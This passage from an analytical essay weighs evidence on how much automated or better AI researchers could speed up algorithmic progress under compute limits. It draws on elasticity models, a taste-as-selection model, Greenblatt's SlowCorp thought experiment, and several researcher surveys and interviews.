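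Multiplying the speed-ups together is unreliable, partly because the savings overlap. If 40% of compute goes on runs with bugs, checking the code beforehand could make research up to 1.67 times as fast. Stopping the faulty runs immediately would achieve nearly the same. Multiplying the two gives a speed-up of 2.8, but the company can only save that compute once. The individual factors are also guesses, as the authors stress.

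### Taste as choosing among experiments

The largest factors in the table are for taste. An early computer model by Lifland, described in *Pseudocode for the model*, shows how taste could have such a large effect. The model has a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each of which takes a different amount of time and yields a different gain in algorithmic efficiency. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the largest gain for the time it takes, so a team with taste 100 runs the best of a hundred.

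The benefit of better taste depends on how much experiments differ in value. Costs aside, if their values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average experiment is worth half the maximum and the best of a hundred is worth nearly all of it. A taste of 100, meaning the ability to pick the best of a hundred, therefore nearly doubles the value of each experiment, and even perfect taste could not more than double it.

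Now suppose that the values of experiments follow an exponential distribution, in which most experiments are worth little and higher values are steadily rarer. The best of T experiments is then expected to be worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T times as much as the average experiment, or about 5.2 times as much when T = 100.

When the value of experiments follows a heavy-tailed distribution, a few are worth far more than the rest. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for example, the chance that an experiment is at least x times as good as the worst one is 1/x². One experiment in a hundred is then at least ten times as good as the worst, and one in ten thousand is at least a hundred times as good. The best of a hundred experiments is worth about 8.9 times the average experiment.

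| Spread of values | Gain with T = 10 | Gain with T = 100 | Gain with T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exponential | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 28 |

With a taste of 10, the exponential and Pareto cases give almost the same gain. They differ only at higher levels, where the Pareto gain grows with the square root of taste, so each tenfold rise in taste makes experiments about three times as valuable. Lifland's own model uses lognormal distributions, for which the gain depends on the spread.

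Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually choose experiments well enough to make research at least a thousand times as productive as it is when the best people choose. In the selection model, the taste needed for a thousandfold gain over a random choice depends on how values are distributed. It is about 1.3 million if they follow the Pareto distribution, and a number more than 400 digits long if they follow the exponential one. If they are uniform, no level of taste is enough.

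Taste may involve more than selection, however. *You can't skip exploration* describes it as also including the ability to come up with promising proposals more often and perhaps to refine them. A researcher who does this improves the pool of proposals, and so is no longer limited to the best experiment that others have thought of.

Taste also matters more when there is less compute per idea. Suppose a company has a list of a hundred possible experiments whose values are exponentially distributed. If it can run only one, the one it picks with perfect taste will on average be 5.2 times as valuable as one picked at random. If it can run ten, the best ten will on average be 3.3 times as valuable as a random ten. If it can run all hundred, taste affects only the order in which it runs them. If the company's compute stayed fixed while AI systems proposed more and more experiments, it could run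 a smaller share of them, and taste would matter more.

All these figures assume that the team can tell which experiment is best before running any of them. Suppose instead that an experiment's value is the product of two unrelated factors, only one of which researchers can foresee. Choosing the best of a hundred experiments then brings a gain only from differences in the foreseeable factor. If that factor is uniformly distributed, choosing this way only doubles the average value, even if luck makes some experiments a thousand times as valuable as others. A few ideas, such as the Transformer, turned out to be worth far more than the rest, but this is evidence of large gains from better judgment only if someone could have foreseen their value.

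The AI researcher Sholto Douglas, in an interview quoted in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, says that many researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is choosing among them "under very imperfect information". Language models offer a way to measure how predictable research outcomes are. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports 63.6% accuracy for a system that predicts which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% on a similar task for a small model with 8 billion parameters, after training on pairs of ideas and their results.

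If the values of ideas follow an exponential distribution, a team that picks the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time gets 14% more value on average than one that chooses at random. With 77.1% accuracy it gets 27% more, and with perfect foresight 50% more. A team could gain more by comparing many ideas, and it would probably make fewer mistakes when the difference in value was large. But experiments have value beyond their benchmark scores, because some of the most useful ones fail in a way that changes what researchers do next.

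When researchers cannot predict an outcome by reasoning, a test that uses little compute may help. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes a result about A/B tests, in which an online company tries a change on some of its users. If the values of the possible changes have a heavy enough tail, the company should run many tests with few users in each. If the tail is light and the company has few users, it should put them all into one test.

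The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose a team tests a hundred ideas at 1% of full size and then runs the winner at full size. Together, these runs use as much compute as two full-size experiments. If the small tests always identify the best idea, the team gets 4.4 times as much value from each unit of compute in the Pareto case and 2.6 times as much in the exponential case, but gains nothing in the uniform case.

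Small experiments are harder to rely on in AI research than in A/B testing, though, because small training runs can consistently favour methods that fail in large models. A small A/B test is noisy, but its errors do not favour one kind of idea over another. Repeating small training runs does not reveal their bias, so researchers still need either some larger runs or a theory of what changes with size.

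### The slow company and the automated one

Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much progress a company would lose if its researchers were slower, fewer and less able. Their thought experiment, which is mainly Greenblatt's, compares three imaginary companies that each use the same total compute, equal to ten million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
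| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company's usual mix after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work fifty times as fast as people, so they get fifty years of working time in a calendar year. The company runs ten million chips during that year, which for these researchers is equivalent to having 200,000 chips for fifty years.

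Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp again multiplies working time by about fifty, but it multiplies staff by fifty rather than five because he expects a larger parallelisation penalty in a larger company. With the penalties he assumes, each step multiplies useful parallel labour by about three. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty.

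The argument depends on symmetry, the idea that improving researchers helps about as much as making them worse hurts. Greenblatt defends it by imagining aliens who have as much compute as we do but think fifty times slower than people, and whose AI researchers are only as good as the median human ones. If SlowCorp would be far behind NormalCorp, then the aliens would benefit greatly from researchers as fast and as good as ours. Greenblatt sees no reason why the benefits of better and faster researchers should run out at exactly the human level.

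In the constant-elasticity formula, the symmetry between SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp depends on ρ. Ignoring researcher quality, each step between companies is a 150-fold change in labour, made up of a factor of 50 for time and 3 for staff. With equal weights and ρ at 0, SlowCorp is 12 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is 12 times faster. With ρ at −0.4, SlowCorp is 36 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is only about 4 times faster. Someone who believes in a strict compute limit should therefore expect SlowCorp to do even worse than Greenblatt expects, so being sure that SlowCorp would struggle is not a reason to reject such a limit.

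The result is lopsided because the formula starts from a point where labour and compute are equally useful. Greenblatt considers the possibility that real companies are at such a point, since they can shift money between salaries and chips until both bring the same gain. He compares this with growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times the water would hardly improve it.

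He gives two reasons for doubting that this matters much. First, compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, though this is weaker evidence if near-frontier experiments are the real limit. Second, companies cannot get much faster or much better researchers by paying more, so they have never been able to trade researchers' speed and quality against chips. The second reason is more persuasive, but it holds only if faster and better researchers can do something that more researchers cannot, so it depends on Davidson's argument.

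A commenter on the thought experiment objects that AI companies have adapted to their current mix of staff and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary large training run. A company suddenly put in this position would struggle, but one that had always worked this way would have automated many of its tests and learned to finish a large run in a day. Part of SlowCorp's disadvantage therefore comes from the sudden change. AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit from a sudden change, so its speed-up could be smaller than SlowCorp's slowdown. The commenter tried to estimate how well a fully adapted SlowCorp would do but couldn't.

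Another commenter proposes a version that avoids some of these difficulties. Each company has fifty years and 200,000 chips, but SlowCorp's staff work only one four-hour session a year, NormalCorp's work one month a year, and AutomatedCorp's work continuously. The commenter expects this SlowCorp to achieve a lot more than the original one, though still much less than AutomatedCorp. This version comes closer to the real disagreement, which is how much better a year of experiments would be if their planners had all year to think instead of an afternoon. A third commenter suspects that the benefit of thinking longer about an experiment falls off steeply.

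Greenblatt also points out that the changes in researcher quality are not symmetric. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, whereas AutomatedCorp only adds more people at the level of NormalCorp's best, who already include perhaps a fifth of the world's top thousand researchers. If a few people make most of the important choices, losing them does more harm than adding others like them does good. In the selection model, a company that lets one researcher with a taste of 100 choose every experiment gains nothing when everyone else's taste rises to 100.

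A true mirror image would make every researcher better by the same amount, making the best superhuman. Greenblatt left this version out because it is harder to picture, and because he expects the first fully automated companies to have many AI researchers at the level of the best people rather than a few far above it. How much these AI researchers add depends on how many of a company's experiments its best people already choose, and at a company with 4,000 researchers and engineers, the best people can hardly choose them all.

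## What AI researchers think a company of top researchers would gain

People who have worked at an AI company are probably best placed to guess how much one would gain from better researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight of them in the small survey that Davidson cites.

### The eight-person survey

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who were or had been researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies. Everyone at the first company is as good as the best person at the respondent's real company, while everyone at the second is as good as the median person there. The respondents estimated how much faster research would go at the first company.

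The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers, so their friends thought ability mattered even more than the two of them did.

The median answer for research taste alone was 3.25 times. If the parts multiply, everything else, mainly engineering, makes research a further 1.9 times as fast. That split is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people. But the respondents apparently thought the best people stand out more for choosing experiments and interpreting results than for coding.

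### What a real company would gain

A real AI company already employs its best researchers, so bringing everyone else up to their level would speed up its research by less than the 6.25 times that an all-median company would gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland split this gain into two equal steps by taking its square root, 2.5. They assume that a real company does research 2.5 times as fast as the all-median company, and that the all-best company is 2.5 times as fast again. Their 90% range for the real company's gain is 1.25 to 5 times.

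Taking the arithmetic midpoint gives a lower figure. If a company whose researchers are all median works at a pace of 1, and one whose researchers all match the best works at 6.25, a company halfway between them works at about 3.6. Raising all its researchers to the level of the best would then make research only 1.7 times as fast.

As with Greenblatt's AutomatedCorp, the gain depends on how much of the research the best people already direct. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, gives the best researcher in a thousand 3.7 times the taste of the median one. It treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste, which is only about 1.09 times the median because top researchers are so rare in the model. Raising everyone to the top level would therefore multiply the company's taste by 3.4, nearly as much as the 3.7-fold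 gap between the median researcher and the best.

A commenter on the model objects that the best people contribute more than an average implies, because they set research directions for others. The modellers replied that they had meant to change the averaging but ran out of time. If the best people already made every important choice, an upgrade would hardly improve the company's taste. The square root lies between these extremes, but Kokotajlo and Lifland chose it by judgement and had no data on where real companies fall.

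### The step from the 90th percentile to the top

The benefits of ability may level off near the top even if there is a large gap between the best researchers and the median. If they do, a company could get most of the gain by hiring people as good as its 90th-percentile researchers. One of the modellers addressed this in the comments, using a later survey of 12 people.

The group placed researchers on a bell curve of ability and used the respondents' answers to calculate how much taste rises with each standard deviation. It compared this rate between the 90th percentile and the best researcher with the rate between the median and the best. The median ratio of the first rate to the second was 1.01 for a company of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a company of 100, so the respondents saw almost no levelling off in taste near the top.

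If the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median taste, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, that factor is about 1.5. A researcher at the 90th percentile would then have 1.7 times the median taste, less than half the best researcher's. A company staffed entirely at that level would still fall far short of one where everyone matched the best researcher.

The modeller who reported these results advised taking them "with a huge grain of salt". They depend on the assumed bell curve and on the number of researchers that respondents had in mind. They also describe only the shape of the gap between the best and median researchers, not its size. Someone who thinks the best researchers are twice as good as the median and someone who thinks they are 20 times as good could both give answers with a ratio of 1.

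### Eight friends as a sample

The median of eight answers is the midpoint of the middle two, so a median of 6.25 could come from 5 and 7.5, or from 2.5 and 10. A ninth answer could have moved the median to either of the middle two. If the eight respondents had been a random sample of staff, there would be a 93% chance that the median for all staff lay between the second-lowest and second-highest answers. That range is likely to be wide when people are guessing about something this unfamiliar.

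The eight were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland, two forecasters who expect very fast AI progress. Friends often share assumptions, and some of the eight may have already discussed the subject with them. People who see talent as decisive may also be more likely to expect AI to transform research, and so to know forecasters who agree with them. This selection would probably raise the answers.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers about the automation of AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including people from Anthropic, Meta and several universities as well as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Asking a group this broad about all-best and all-median companies would reduce the dependence on one circle of friends, but the question would be just as hard to answer.

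A related survey suggests that a differently chosen group might give lower figures. METR (2025), which tests the abilities of AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. The respondents gave only about a 20% chance that AI progress would more than triple in speed, even if AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects.

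That result is consistent with the figure of 2.5, because METR asked about AI progress as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute. If algorithmic progress supplies the other half and becomes 2.5 times as fast, overall progress becomes only 1.75 times as fast. But AIs doing research would also be faster and more numerous than people, so anyone who expected a 2.5-fold gain from researcher quality alone would probably put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 20%.

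### What "as good as the best" could mean

The best researcher in a large company is likely to be further above the median than the best in a small one. With the spread of taste in the later model, the best of 100 researchers has about 2.7 times the median taste, the best of 1,000 has 3.7 times and the best of 10,000 has 4.8 times. So two respondents who agree about how researchers differ could still give different answers if one has a team in mind and the other the whole company.

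"Best" could also mean either the best all-round researcher or the best person at each job. Someone brilliant at choosing experiments may be an ordinary engineer. A company would gain more if all its staff matched its best engineer at engineering and its best scientist at science than if they all matched its best all-round researcher.

Respondents may also mistake the advantages of a senior post for ability. Companies tend to give successful researchers more compute, better projects and more help. Suppose a star has ten times as much compute as a median colleague. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 1, the extra compute alone would make the star's research 3.2 times as fast, a difference about as large as the whole taste gap in the survey. A company with fixed compute can't give everyone a star's share. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the comparison assumes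 a fixed compute budget, but their paraphrase of the question doesn't mention compute, so respondents may not have held it fixed.

Respondents may also have reported how much more a top worker gets done instead of how much faster the company would progress. If each person's labour became 6.25 times as valuable, research would go 2.5 times as fast with an elasticity of 1, and about 2.1 times as fast with ρ at −0.4. The questionnaire also asked how much AI tools were already speeding up algorithmic progress. Its organisers later suspected, from answers to other questions, that at least two people had not understood the difference between labour and overall progress.

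Two such mistakes could matter a lot in a survey of eight people. If the two highest answers came from people who made this mistake, leaving them out would lower the median to the midpoint between the third- and fourth-lowest answers.

The survey question also leaves out the blind spots that copies of one AI system would share. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this loss of diversity would multiply the pace of research by between 0.28 and 0.95. Multiplying that by the gain of 2.5 gives an overall factor of between 0.7 and 2.4. At the lower end, a company would make slower progress with copies of its best researcher than with its present mixed staff.

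Nobody has seen a company staffed entirely by the best researchers or entirely by median ones, so the respondents couldn't check their judgement against real outcomes. They had seen colleagues succeed and fail, but success in research depends partly on luck, and most people know only a small part of a large company's work. People can misjudge even their own productivity. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI tools were speeding them up.

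The respondents were better placed to judge whether the difference is small or large. They had worked with both strong and ordinary researchers, so a median answer above 6 would be surprising if replacing ordinary colleagues with the best sped up research by only 20%. The survey is reasonable evidence that researcher quality matters a good deal, but we can't use it to tell a threefold gain from a tenfold one.

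### The survey and the compute ceiling

That uncertainty matters when comparing the survey with the sceptics' economic model. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, limited compute caps research at about 5.7 times its starting pace. If the all-median company is the starting point and quality counts only as extra labour, even researchers of unlimited ability could not produce the 6.25-fold gain that survey respondents expected from people as good as their best colleagues.

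The table shows how many times more valuable each person's labour would have to become to produce the two gains, with α = 0.5.

| ρ | Ceiling | Labour needed for a 2.5-fold gain | Labour needed for a 6.25-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6.3 times | 39 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 6.9 times | 59 times |
| −0.2 | 32 | 7.7 times | 116 times |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 10.8 times | impossible |
| −1 | 2 | impossible | impossible |

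The estimate of 6.25 may be too high. It is only about 10% above the ceiling, a tiny difference for a survey this small. But lowering it slightly would not help much, because the formula requires enormous improvements in labour to get close to the ceiling. Even a fivefold gain would require each person's labour to become about 1,700 times as valuable. The true gain would have to be far below 6.25 for the formula to fit a believable difference between colleagues.

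The borrowed elasticity or the weight on compute may be wrong instead. Raising ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 makes a 6.25-fold gain possible, but only if the best people's labour is worth 116 times the median. Keeping ρ at −0.4 and lowering α to 0.3 reduces that multiple to about 30. A weight of 0.3 would mean that labour is now the scarcer input. The survey cannot show whether to change ρ or α, because different combinations of them can produce the same gain.

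Researcher quality may also multiply the whole output, in which case researchers only 6.25 times as good would produce a 6.25-fold gain. If quality improved only the use of compute, the fixed supply of labour would impose the same ceiling.

The respondents' answers about taste make this explanation plausible. If better taste makes every experiment 3.25 times as valuable, and better engineering counts as extra labour and supplies the remaining 1.9-fold gain, then with ρ at −0.4 the best engineers' labour needs to be worth only 4.7 times that of the median. That is much easier to believe than a factor of 39 or 116, and it leaves the borrowed elasticity unchanged. But this calculation assumes that taste multiplies everything a company does, and the survey did not ask how taste produces its effect.

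The figure of 2.5 for upgrading a real company, by contrast, is compatible with the sceptics' elasticity even if quality counts only as labour. With ρ at −0.4, a gain of 2.5 is well below the ceiling and requires the average value of each person's labour to rise about 11-fold. That is a big improvement, but not much more than the 6.3-fold rise needed if there is no ceiling.

Even an all-best company 6.25 times as fast as an all-median one is compatible with that elasticity if the real company is the starting point. Davidson uses equal weights to describe companies as they are now, with mixed staff. If the real company's pace is 1, the all-median company runs at 0.4 and the all-best company at 2.5, both below the ceiling of 5.7. With ρ at −0.4, the best people's labour must then be worth about 53 times that of the median, compared with 39 times if ρ is 0.

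The survey therefore conflicts with a ceiling of 5.7 only if labour and compute have equal weight at the all-median company. But a gain of 2.5 does conflict with lower ceilings. If ρ is −1, as in the harmonic mean that Jones uses, equal weights give a ceiling of 2. In that case, either the best researchers would help a real company less than Kokotajlo and Lifland think, or compute has less weight than labour, or researcher quality affects more than labour.

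## What AI researchers say about speed, extra workers and less compute

The eight respondents to Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey judged how valuable more capable colleagues would be. Other researchers have estimated how much a company would gain from faster or additional staff, or lose with less compute. Together, these answers allow a rough estimate of how much compute better researchers are worth.

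### Thirty copies, each thirty times as fast

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy had the original's skills and thought 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. The copies ran on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. The interviewees estimated how long one of their own big projects would have taken at this company, and then how quickly the company would make several years of normal AI progress.

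Because the copies are no abler than the originals, the answers concern only speed and numbers. Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said that experiments were already queuing for compute. They still expected progress to be roughly 2 to 20 times faster. Their individual answers, as multiples of the normal pace, were:

| Researcher | Own project | All AI progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | Better allocation of staff and chips |
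|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs | about the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster | little |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

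Some researchers gave a range for AI progress because their answer depended on how far ahead they looked. Researcher 1 thought three years of progress would take two years, but thirty years of progress would take only ten. Researcher 4 instead expected the pace to slow from ten times normal to about twice normal, with the first three years of progress taking less than four months and the next seven taking about three years.

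The interviewees gave reasons for both patterns. One thought the company would use up the readily available improvements and then make smaller and smaller gains from work on algorithms unless it got more compute. Another expected a discovery as important as the Transformer within three to ten years, which would create a lot of exploratory work for the copies to speed up.

These figures cover all AI progress, including progress from additional chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the average of the five figures at about 5. They count algorithmic progress as half of the total, so they double the average to estimate the effect on algorithmic progress. More exactly, if the half from training compute continues at its old pace, algorithmic progress has to be 9 times as fast for the total to be 5 times as fast.

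In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour gives a ninefold speed-up if ρ is about −0.23. That value is just below the range Davidson prefers, and it means limited compute caps the speed-up at about 21 times. This assumes all thirty copies are fully useful. One interviewee warned that adding engineers can slow a project down, because they create work for one another. If output grows only with the square root of headcount, thirty copies do the work of five or six. A ninefold speed-up then requires ρ to be about −0.11, which raises the cap to more than 500 times.

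The average also combines very different answers from five researchers who had all worked at leading AI companies. Researcher 1's lowest answer implies that algorithmic progress would only double in speed, which is what the formula gives for 900 times the labour when ρ is −1, a value that means very strong complementarity. Researcher 3's answer implies a 39-fold speed-up, which is more than the formula gives even when ρ is 0 and there is no ceiling on the speed-up.

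### Choosing experiments and trusting small ones

Much of this spread comes from disagreement about how much better the copies could use the same chips. One interviewee thought that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at this. Another comment was that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". But one researcher thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, as in the Pareto example, so the copies could pick more of the rare valuable ones. Another suggestion was that AI systems could read the entire research literature, which no person can.

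The researchers also disagreed about how much small experiments would help. Their estimates of the gain from using smaller experiments wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. Fast coders could run many more of these, but one interviewee warned that the results might not carry over to large models. The interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

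The researchers disagreed most about the allocation of staff and chips. One view was that companies already use their chips about as well as they can, especially for large experiments. A researcher who expected large gains argued that people in big companies often work toward conflicting goals, that executives cannot absorb all the information they need, and that copies of one system might coordinate better. But the same researcher suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies run despite these problems.

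The detailed estimates do not always match the overall ones. Researcher 3's four factors multiply to at least 400, but their overall estimate was that progress would be 20 times faster. Researcher 5's factors multiply to about 1.5, but their overall estimate was 3 to 10. These estimates don't quite contradict each other, because most of the factors refer only to the experimental part of a project, some of the savings overlap, and the copies could help in other ways, such as writing better training data. But the differences suggest that the interviewees had no settled view of how the gains would combine.

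Forethought found the five interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews are therefore more useful for showing the range of opinion than for estimating the average. Even among these five, most thought that 900 times the labour would bring far less than 900 times the progress.

### Ten times the compute, or a tenth of it

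Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite two informal polls about compute. In a Twitter poll, 185 people said how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. The median answer was near the top of the 1.2 to 2 times range. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, and their median was 1.18 times. With a tenth of their compute, the six said they would work at a median of 60% of their normal pace, with answers ranging from 20% to 100%.

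The last question can be used to estimate the value of speed. Like AutomatedCorp's staff, researchers who think thirty times faster have less compute for each hour of thought, in this case a thirtieth as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that the Slack respondents did less compute-intensive work than researchers at the leading companies, so they lowered the 60% to 40%. They then estimated that research with a thirtieth of the compute would go at 22% of the normal pace. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they rounded to a sevenfold speed-up.

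If every tenfold cut in compute leaves exactly 40% of the pace, a cut to a thirtieth leaves 26%, and staff who are thirty times faster speed up research about 7.7 times. With the 60% that the six respondents gave, the speed-up would be 14. The adjustment from 60% to 40% is reasonable, but Kokotajlo and Lifland had no data on its size, and it roughly halves the result.

The six respondents on Slack expected a tenfold cut in compute to slow them down by a factor of about 1.7, but a tenfold increase to speed them up by a factor of only 1.18. The constant-elasticity formula also gives a larger effect for a cut than for an increase when labour and compute are complements.

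It reproduces both medians if ρ is about −0.6 and compute has a weight of 0.12. That ρ is lower than the sceptics' −0.4, but the ceiling is about 38 because compute has so little weight. Six people's answers are too few to establish such a curve, and compute surely has more weight in frontier research.

An older survey suggests similar limits on what extra compute can do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked experts how unlimited compute would affect the pace of AI research. Only about half (51.2%) expected the pace to at least double.

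### An exchange rate between researchers and chips

If better staff and extra compute both speed up research, it should be possible to calculate how much extra compute would bring the same gain as better staff. The calculation below uses figures from Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast and the surveys, but does not appear in any of them.

Suppose again that cutting compute to a tenth slows research to 40% of its pace, and that the same rule applies to increases. Ten times the compute would then make research 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a real company would speed up by the same factor if all its researchers were as good as its best, so this improvement in staff would have the same effect as ten times the compute. The 6.25-fold gap between an all-best and an all-median company is 2.5 × 2.5, which would be equivalent to a hundred times the compute.

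More generally, if a tenth of the compute leaves a share s of the pace, a gain of g from better staff is worth this multiple of compute:

10^(log g / log(1/s))

The next table repeats the calculation with the median Slack answer of 60% and the lowest one of 20%.

| Pace with a tenth of the compute | Speed-up from staff 30 times faster | Compute worth a 2.5-fold gain | Compute worth a 6.25-fold gain |
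|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 times | 4 times | 14 times |
| 40% | 7.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 60% | 14 times | about 60 times | about 4,000 times |

The numbers in the middle row are round only because two guesses happen to combine that way. Raising the first guess from 40% to 60% makes a company staffed entirely by the best researchers worth forty times as much compute as before. The result is so sensitive to this guess because the less researchers depend on compute, the more compute it takes to match a given gain from better staff.

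The calculation is especially doubtful for increases in compute. If ten times the compute made research 2.5 times as fast, the median in the Twitter poll should have been above 2. A version that treats compute and researchers as complements fits better. With ρ at −0.4 and a weight of 0.29 on compute, research runs at 40% of its pace with a tenth of the compute and 22% with a thirtieth, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated. Ten times the compute then makes research 1.6 times as fast, which is within the Twitter band. But even unlimited compute makes it only 2.4 times as fast, so in this version extra compute alone could not match a 2.5-fold gain from better staff.

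A safer question is how much compute a company could lose without slowing down if all its staff became as good as its best. If better staff multiply the whole output by 2.5, they make up for a tenfold cut in compute under both the simple rule and the version with complements. A 6.25-fold gain makes up for a hundredfold cut under the simple rule, but only about a 48-fold cut in the version with complements.

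These answers assume that better staff bring the same proportional gain however little compute they have. If better staff instead count only as extra labour, part of that gain disappears as compute shrinks. In the version with complements, staff who would make today's company 2.5 times as fast could then make up for only a sixfold cut in compute. That is still a large cut, but the estimate depends on a gain inferred from eight people and a loss adjusted from six people's answers.

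### Larger surveys of the field

Larger surveys have covered researchers outside the leading companies. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 survey of US AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two thirds of those who completed it worked in universities.

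Ninety per cent of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of people than for lack of compute. However, 76% had revised projects at least sometimes in the past two years because they lacked compute.

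The survey is good evidence that talent was scarce, but talent can be scarce without being a substitute for compute. Researchers also tend to choose work they have the resources for. One respondent deliberately picked projects that needed little compute, and said there were several lifetimes' worth of them. Someone who does this will seldom report a shortage of compute, even if limited compute rules out whole areas of research.

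Heavy users of compute worried more about future shortages than other respondents did, and changed their plans more often for lack of compute. According to CSET's summary, they were also more likely to make compute their first budget priority. Researchers at the leading companies are presumably more like these heavy users than like the typical respondent, but Gelles and colleagues had too few heavy users to draw firm conclusions about them.

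AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) came closer to asking about the trade-off. It drew 738 responses from researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, though each person saw only some of the questions. The median answer to one question was that there would have been 25% less progress over the past decade with half as many researchers "of the same quality". Another question asked about a period in which the cost of computing hardware had fallen 20-fold. The median answer was that there would have been 60% less progress if the cost had fallen only fivefold.

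The two changes differ in size: the first halves the number of researchers, while the second leaves a quarter as much compute per dollar by the end of the period. If halving the number of researchers reduces progress by 25%, halving it again would bring the total reduction to 44%, which is closer to the 60% for less compute but still below it. So these respondents thought compute mattered more than the number of researchers, though not overwhelmingly.

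The figure of 60% is odd, however. A fivefold fall in hardware costs allows about half as many doublings of compute as a 20-fold fall. If every doubling adds the same amount of progress, even respondents who credited cheaper hardware with all the progress should have answered about 50%. Some may have misread the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suspected the same when they repeated these questions in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, because unusually many people answered 0% or 100%. Their respondents again thought that slower falls in hardware costs would have reduced progress the most, and that less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least.

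Nobody asked these larger groups about better researchers, so their answers are most relevant to the value of extra staff. Both sides of the dispute expect compute to limit that value more than the value of better researchers.

### Forecasts and interviews since 2025

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was. The survey defined this as effective compute growing by as large a factor in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. With no assumption about what AI could do, the experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they were told to assume that AI outperformed people on month-long projects, the experts' median barely changed, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

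This is a demanding test of faster research, because both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much. If chips again supply half of current growth, algorithmic progress has to become five times as fast to triple the total, and it has to do so within a couple of years. A low probability could therefore reflect the deadline as much as any belief about compute.

The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. So they seem to have doubted mainly that AI could do the whole job. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even if the panel agreed. METR reports that participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and that participants may have understood the acceleration differently.

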